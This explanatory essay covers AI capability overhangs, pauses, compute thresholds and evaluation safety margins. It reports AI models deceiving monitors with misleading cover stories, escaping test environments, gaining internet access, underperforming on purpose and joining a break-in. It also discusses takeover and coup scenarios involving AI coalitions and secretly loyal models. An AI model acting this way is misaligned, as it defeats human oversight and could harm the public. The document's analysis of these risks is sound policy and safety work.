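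More computing power also gives a shorter lead than one might expect. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet its models did not stay far ahead. One reason is that later developers need much less compute to reach a level of capability that someone else has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed falls by comparing the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025 at each level of capability. It gives a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on how the results are combined. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, was threefold.

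If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

At MIRI's forecast of 20-fold a year, that takes about nine months. At the older threefold rate, it takes 25 months. MIRI's 80% range for the coming year runs from twofold to 200-fold, which gives anywhere from five months to more than three years. The leader will have advanced in the meantime, so the follower stays roughly that far behind. Followers also learn from published methods and from the answers of public models, so costs might fall more slowly if the leaders released less of either.

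Theft could close the gap in a day. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI companies can't prevent a determined state from stealing their models with current cybersecurity. AI Frontiers cites a scale from the research organisation RAND on which level 5 means secure against the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. A thief who took a publicly released model would still be months behind, so unreleased internal models are the more valuable target. The thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. A country with a tenth of the hardware could run only about a tenth as many copies, and it would have to steal again when the next model was ready.

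### An AI system with its own aims

Members of a human conspiracy may resent their leaders or take bribes. Bostrom argued that an AI system might not have this problem, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It could then grow, and keep a secret, more easily than any human organisation.

Copies have not been fully united so far. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack. The rest still carried it out, so a plot may not need every copy to take part. But the copies that stay out would have to keep quiet, and one that considers the plan wrong could report it.

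The company that runs the hardware could switch the system off if it noticed in time. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have proved hard to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Other companies' models could help detect such behaviour, or they could join in. In the discussion below his 2021 review, Kokotajlo described a coup in which AI systems form a coalition against human control, so that no single system would need a large lead.

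An AI might also find human allies. Commenters on Grace's post discussed how Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Critics of the comparison replied that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo accepted the point about allies but thought it made the example more relevant, since an AI could likewise give strategic advice to one side in a human war and end up in charge.

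The Spanish could live off the land, though, while an AI needs electricity, spare parts and new chips. Until robots can supply these, it has to keep many people working for it. That makes complete control much harder to achieve than a catastrophe. Sotala notes that an AI might act before it could hope to gain complete control, for example if it expected a stronger AI to take over first.

### A small group in command

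In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a few people seize control of a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing or informing the authorities, the chance that none of them does is 0.6%. If AI systems replace 90 of those people, that chance rises to 60%.

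They described several ways for a group to get such systems. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only its leader. Someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which might survive as the model helps build its successors and spreads into government and the armed forces. A few people could also keep exclusive access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The debate Mills describes bears on this last danger, because reserving frontier models for internal use would leave a small number of employees with sole access to them.

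Here the copies would act together because somebody had trained them to follow the same orders. Finding a secret loyalty in one copy would reveal it in all of them, but if auditors missed it, replacing one copy with another would not remove the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed audits for hidden loyalties, rules that make AI refuse to help with a coup, and wider access to the strongest systems so that no small group has exclusive use of them. Courts, employees and military officers could also resist if they still controlled something the plotters needed.

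Christiano was sceptical in 2014 that a private group could win by economic strength alone. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought a government would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to submit to it. The leading companies have since grown much larger. By 2025 a single training run cost nearly $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers. The threat of confiscation is still a serious obstacle for a company that openly challenges its government, but it offers no protection against plotters who already control the government.

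Such a group needs a much smaller lead than a project trying to dominate the world, because it has to overcome opposition in only one country. Once it captured the state, it would have that state's position, including its nuclear weapons and its rivals, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

### A state

Some writers expect the first state with very advanced AI to dominate all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself rapidly. In this view, AI would quickly produce new weapons and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate.

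Nuclear retaliation is the hardest part of the claim to defend. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from a counterattack below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads that could survive a first strike, and the attacker can independently stop each one with 99% reliability. The attacker would have only a 13% chance of stopping all 200. For a 90% chance, it would need about 99.95% reliability per warhead, without being able to rehearse under real wartime conditions. A cyberattack on a shared command system could stop many warheads at once, but it could also fail against all of them.

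A state's AI agents would probably be less united than a single company's. They would come from several developers and work for agencies with different interests, under commanders who might disagree. Elected governments also answer to courts and voters, although a secret military programme could escape much of that scrutiny.

Rival states could intervene before the lead became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might dominate opponents who have only today's systems, but not opponents who are slightly behind. It adds that a state at risk of falling further behind would consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. A successful strike could halt the leader's work almost at once. But striking a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous for the attacker, so covert sabotage seems more likely.

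Fear of a decisive advantage can cause a conflict even if the advantage would never have materialised. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments may expect the United States to use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines that the United States is three months ahead of China on the way to superintelligence, and that China considers attacking American data centres. At the present pace, three months is a 1.8-fold difference in time horizon. That gap would justify the risk of an attack only if China's leaders believed it was about to become permanent.

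## What does an overhang mean for pauses and safety thresholds?

Governments and companies that fear a dangerous race can slow development for a while, or set limits that no model may cross without extra safeguards. An overhang complicates both, because unused chips and ideas may pile up during a pause, and a limit may rely on tests that missed part of a model's ability.

### How a pause could store up a jump

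AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) states the argument with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chipmakers keep improving their products during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more computing power, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to the old trend. Safety researchers then have little time to work with each new level of ability, and society has little time to adjust. If this is right, steady progress without a ban might be safer.

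The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to estimate it. They treat the time horizon $Y$ as a function of training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute $E$, and that a shortage of researchers never holds the work back. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so it follows that

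$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

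These results allow a rough calculation for a one-year pause. Epoch AI estimated that the world's raw computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

| What stops for a year | Gain stored in chips | Gain stored in methods | Jump in time horizon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.7-fold |
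| Large training runs and growth in chips | None | 3.5 | 1.8-fold |
| Large training runs and research | 2.6 | None | 1.5-fold |
| All three | None | None | None |

In the first row, the jump equals the progress models would have made that year without the pause, so they return to the old trend but don't rise above it. The pause still delays everything that would have happened during the year, but it ends with a sudden gain. The jump would be larger today, since horizons have recently grown tenfold a year.

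The third row understates the eventual catch-up, because researchers who return to a larger stock of chips can run more experiments and recover some of the missed ideas. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, methods adjust to the available compute with a half-life of months. A pause that stops chips from accumulating therefore causes a longer-lasting delay than one that stops only research.

### Pauses that store less

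Designers of a pause can choose what to limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that the share used to improve capabilities be capped. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

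This design slows progress on new methods but leaves the chips in place. A company could switch the chips back to research as soon as the cap ended, so the compute overhang would remain. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Slower growth in the supply of chips could delay capability milestones by years. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The more distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

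Those dates depend on the assumption that researchers' labour never limits progress, so the model leaves out any speed-up from AI replacing researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 to AI assistance. If that is correct, limiting chips would still slow progress, though by less than the model predicts.

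A pause can also be worthwhile if people use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

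Evaluators could also use a pause to shrink the capability overhang. This carries a risk, because once someone publishes a better way to use a model, everyone with access to the model can adopt it. Still, people can prepare for an ability they know about, and they would rather learn of it from an evaluator than from an attacker.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

AI Impacts searched a database of 135 technologies and 21 of its own case studies, several hundred graphs in all, for precedents. It looked for cases in which something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while the main input kept improving, and fast growth followed.

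The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car took the record that year. Two years of very rapid gains followed, but they did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress paused again.

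Other cases fit less well. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up, but the delay was technical, because the next generation needed three changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper. In a forum discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the US navy between the world wars came up as a partial match, but no other great power's navy showed the pattern.

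AI Impacts concluded that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a faster one. Its explanations are plausible for a long ban imposed by law. Temporary bans tend to last, and governments often replace them with rules stricter than those before the ban. Investors and students turn to other fields. Chipmakers lose one of their largest markets, so chips improve more slowly.

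Only the few graphs that contain a pause with an outside cause test the theory, so the search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest. A commenter at AI Impacts also objected that progress in most technologies is limited mainly by research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' explanations also hardly apply to a company that stops for a few weeks, because its staff stay, its investors wait, and its chip deliveries continue. A short pause is therefore more likely than a long one to be followed by a burst of catch-up progress, but the burst would be smaller.

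### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and other public services kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run and said it might pause again.

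The pause ended on 1 October. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, eleven days of progress lengthen it by about 7%, so even a complete stop could have led to only a small jump afterward. Abandoning the run may have delayed OpenAI more than the pause did.

Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies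 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on danger. In its model, the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research did not stop, so its staff could keep improving the methods that the delayed run will use. Both assessments can be right, because a six-week delay may lose a company its place in the race while hardly changing when the technology becomes dangerous.

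Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The table shows the delays that the AI Futures Project's model predicts if companies keep to such waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

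| Length of each wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The waits add up over several generations of AI models, but research continues during each wait with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The two analyses are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

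A waiting period deliberately creates a small overhang, because the company has a finished model that it does not yet use for research. Evaluators can use those weeks to test the model with better tools and larger budgets before it starts helping to build its successor.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate. If there are six more generations of Claude, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to seek an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

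Commentators agree more about what makes a pause hold. Anthropic has said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the time to build preventative controls. Overhangs give another reason to coordinate, because a company that pauses alone can catch up quickly when it resumes by learning from the methods and models its rivals released in the meantime.

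### Would slower releases help the companies?

Thompson accepts that the leading companies' concern about safety is sincere but thinks a slowdown would also suit their business, because customers would have time to catch up. In March 2026, he argued that changes to Claude Code, more than the model itself, had made Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly so useful. If better software can add that much, companies can keep selling improvements while their models stay the same.

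A commercial benefit doesn't make a slowdown less safe, and it may even help, because a company is more likely to keep a profitable promise. But safety also depends on what the company slows down. Delaying releases shrinks the deployment overhang, but if the company keeps improving its models internally, the gap between its unreleased models and everyone else's grows, and outsiders get less warning of new capabilities.

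### Why compute thresholds miss later gains

Laws that single out powerful models mostly identify them by the number of calculations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above that threshold, and if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework.

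Both laws count more than pretraining compute. The European total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data before release, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But neither counts the compute used to run the model, and a better prompt or scaffold uses no training compute at all. Suppose a model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations to train, and a new scaffold improves it on some dangerous task as much as five times the training compute would. It would then perform that task like a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ calculations, but its legal total would be unchanged.

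Light fine-tuning by another company adds almost nothing to the training compute total either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning to improve a model typically used less than 1% of that compute.

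By December 2026, training compute no longer closely tracked capability. That month, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under $10^{26}$ operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes post-training, and a reply there suggests that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more. California's reporting rule for individual models would therefore not apply to most of Anthropic's releases that year, though the company is covered if it has trained at least one model above $10^{26}$ operations.

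According to a note that Willison (2025) published in March, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ model but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than bigger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a large run. That compute does not normally count towards the finished model's total.

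Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less strict over time. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ calculations today will take $10^{25}$ in about 22 months. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed can complete a training run of $10^{26}$ calculations in 90 days. That is about 2% of the chips Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has, so inspectors would have to find fairly small sites.

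Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the records afterwards, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists. The laws also allow for exceptions and updates. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users, and a California state agency must recommend any updates to the definitions each year from 2027. It is reasonable to use a compute threshold to choose which models to test closely, but being below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

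OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a base model predicts text. Companies would agree on loss limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so it fixes one fault of the legal thresholds. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. It would have missed all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains from that training.

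### How a safety margin works

A limit based on tests has the opposite problem. Tests measure a model's abilities directly, but they may miss some that a better method would bring out. Evaluators can allow for this by first testing the model as hard as they can, with good scaffolds, fine-tuning and large token budgets. They then set the limit below the point at which they think the model would become dangerous, and test again before new gains could use up that safety margin.

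Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of $H_{\text{danger}}$. Let $u$ be the factor by which better elicitation could lengthen the horizon measured in the test, $T$ the time until the next test and $d$ the doubling time of further progress. The highest test result that is still safe is then

$$H_{\text{limit}} = \frac{H_{\text{danger}}}{u \times 2^{T/d}}$$

The table uses an invented danger point of 100 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

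| Time until the next test | Limit if elicitation could double the horizon | Limit if elicitation could quadruple it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 41 hours | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

More frequent tests allow a much higher limit, so a developer has a practical reason to test often. Better elicitation also raises the limit, because evaluators who have already tried the strongest methods can use a smaller $u$. The doubling time in the table suits a model still in training. A finished model would normally improve more slowly, but a new scaffold could use up the whole margin in a day.

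Retesting only on fixed dates is therefore not enough. A developer can also retest after a set gain in capability. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a fourfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.9. New tools, a larger token budget or an unexpected result by an outside user are also good reasons to retest.

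The weak point is $u$, because evaluators can only guess how much capability they have missed. Setting it too low leaves the public exposed, but setting it very high can block harmless models. A model that deliberately underperforms makes $u$ even harder to estimate. The margin also works only if someone acts when a model reaches the limit.

### What companies have to do now

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains most of these steps. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to:

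- test with state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could realistically do, and guard against models that underperform on purpose;
- set safety margins that allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test;
- run lighter tests at set points during development;
- update their report to regulators when something material changes, such as the model's tools or inference compute, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

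The code does not say how large a margin should be. Two companies could follow it and choose very different values of $u$.

Companies' own frameworks vary. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests, which is effectively a safety margin. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These checks catch gains from training earlier than a test at release would.

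Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports. This gives it flexibility if competitors don't stop, but reaching a limit no longer automatically leads to a halt. Lifland thinks rules that block a model until its safeguards are good enough will generally involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to cap research compute, which auditors can count.

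METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, shows how difficult those judgements are. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

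If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, any method that brings out more of their latent ability weakens the safety argument, even if nobody trains a new model. Anthropic would then need to repeat its assessment whenever the best way of using its models changes, as well as when it trains the next one. If good safeguards made the models safe instead, a new elicitation method might not change the conclusion.
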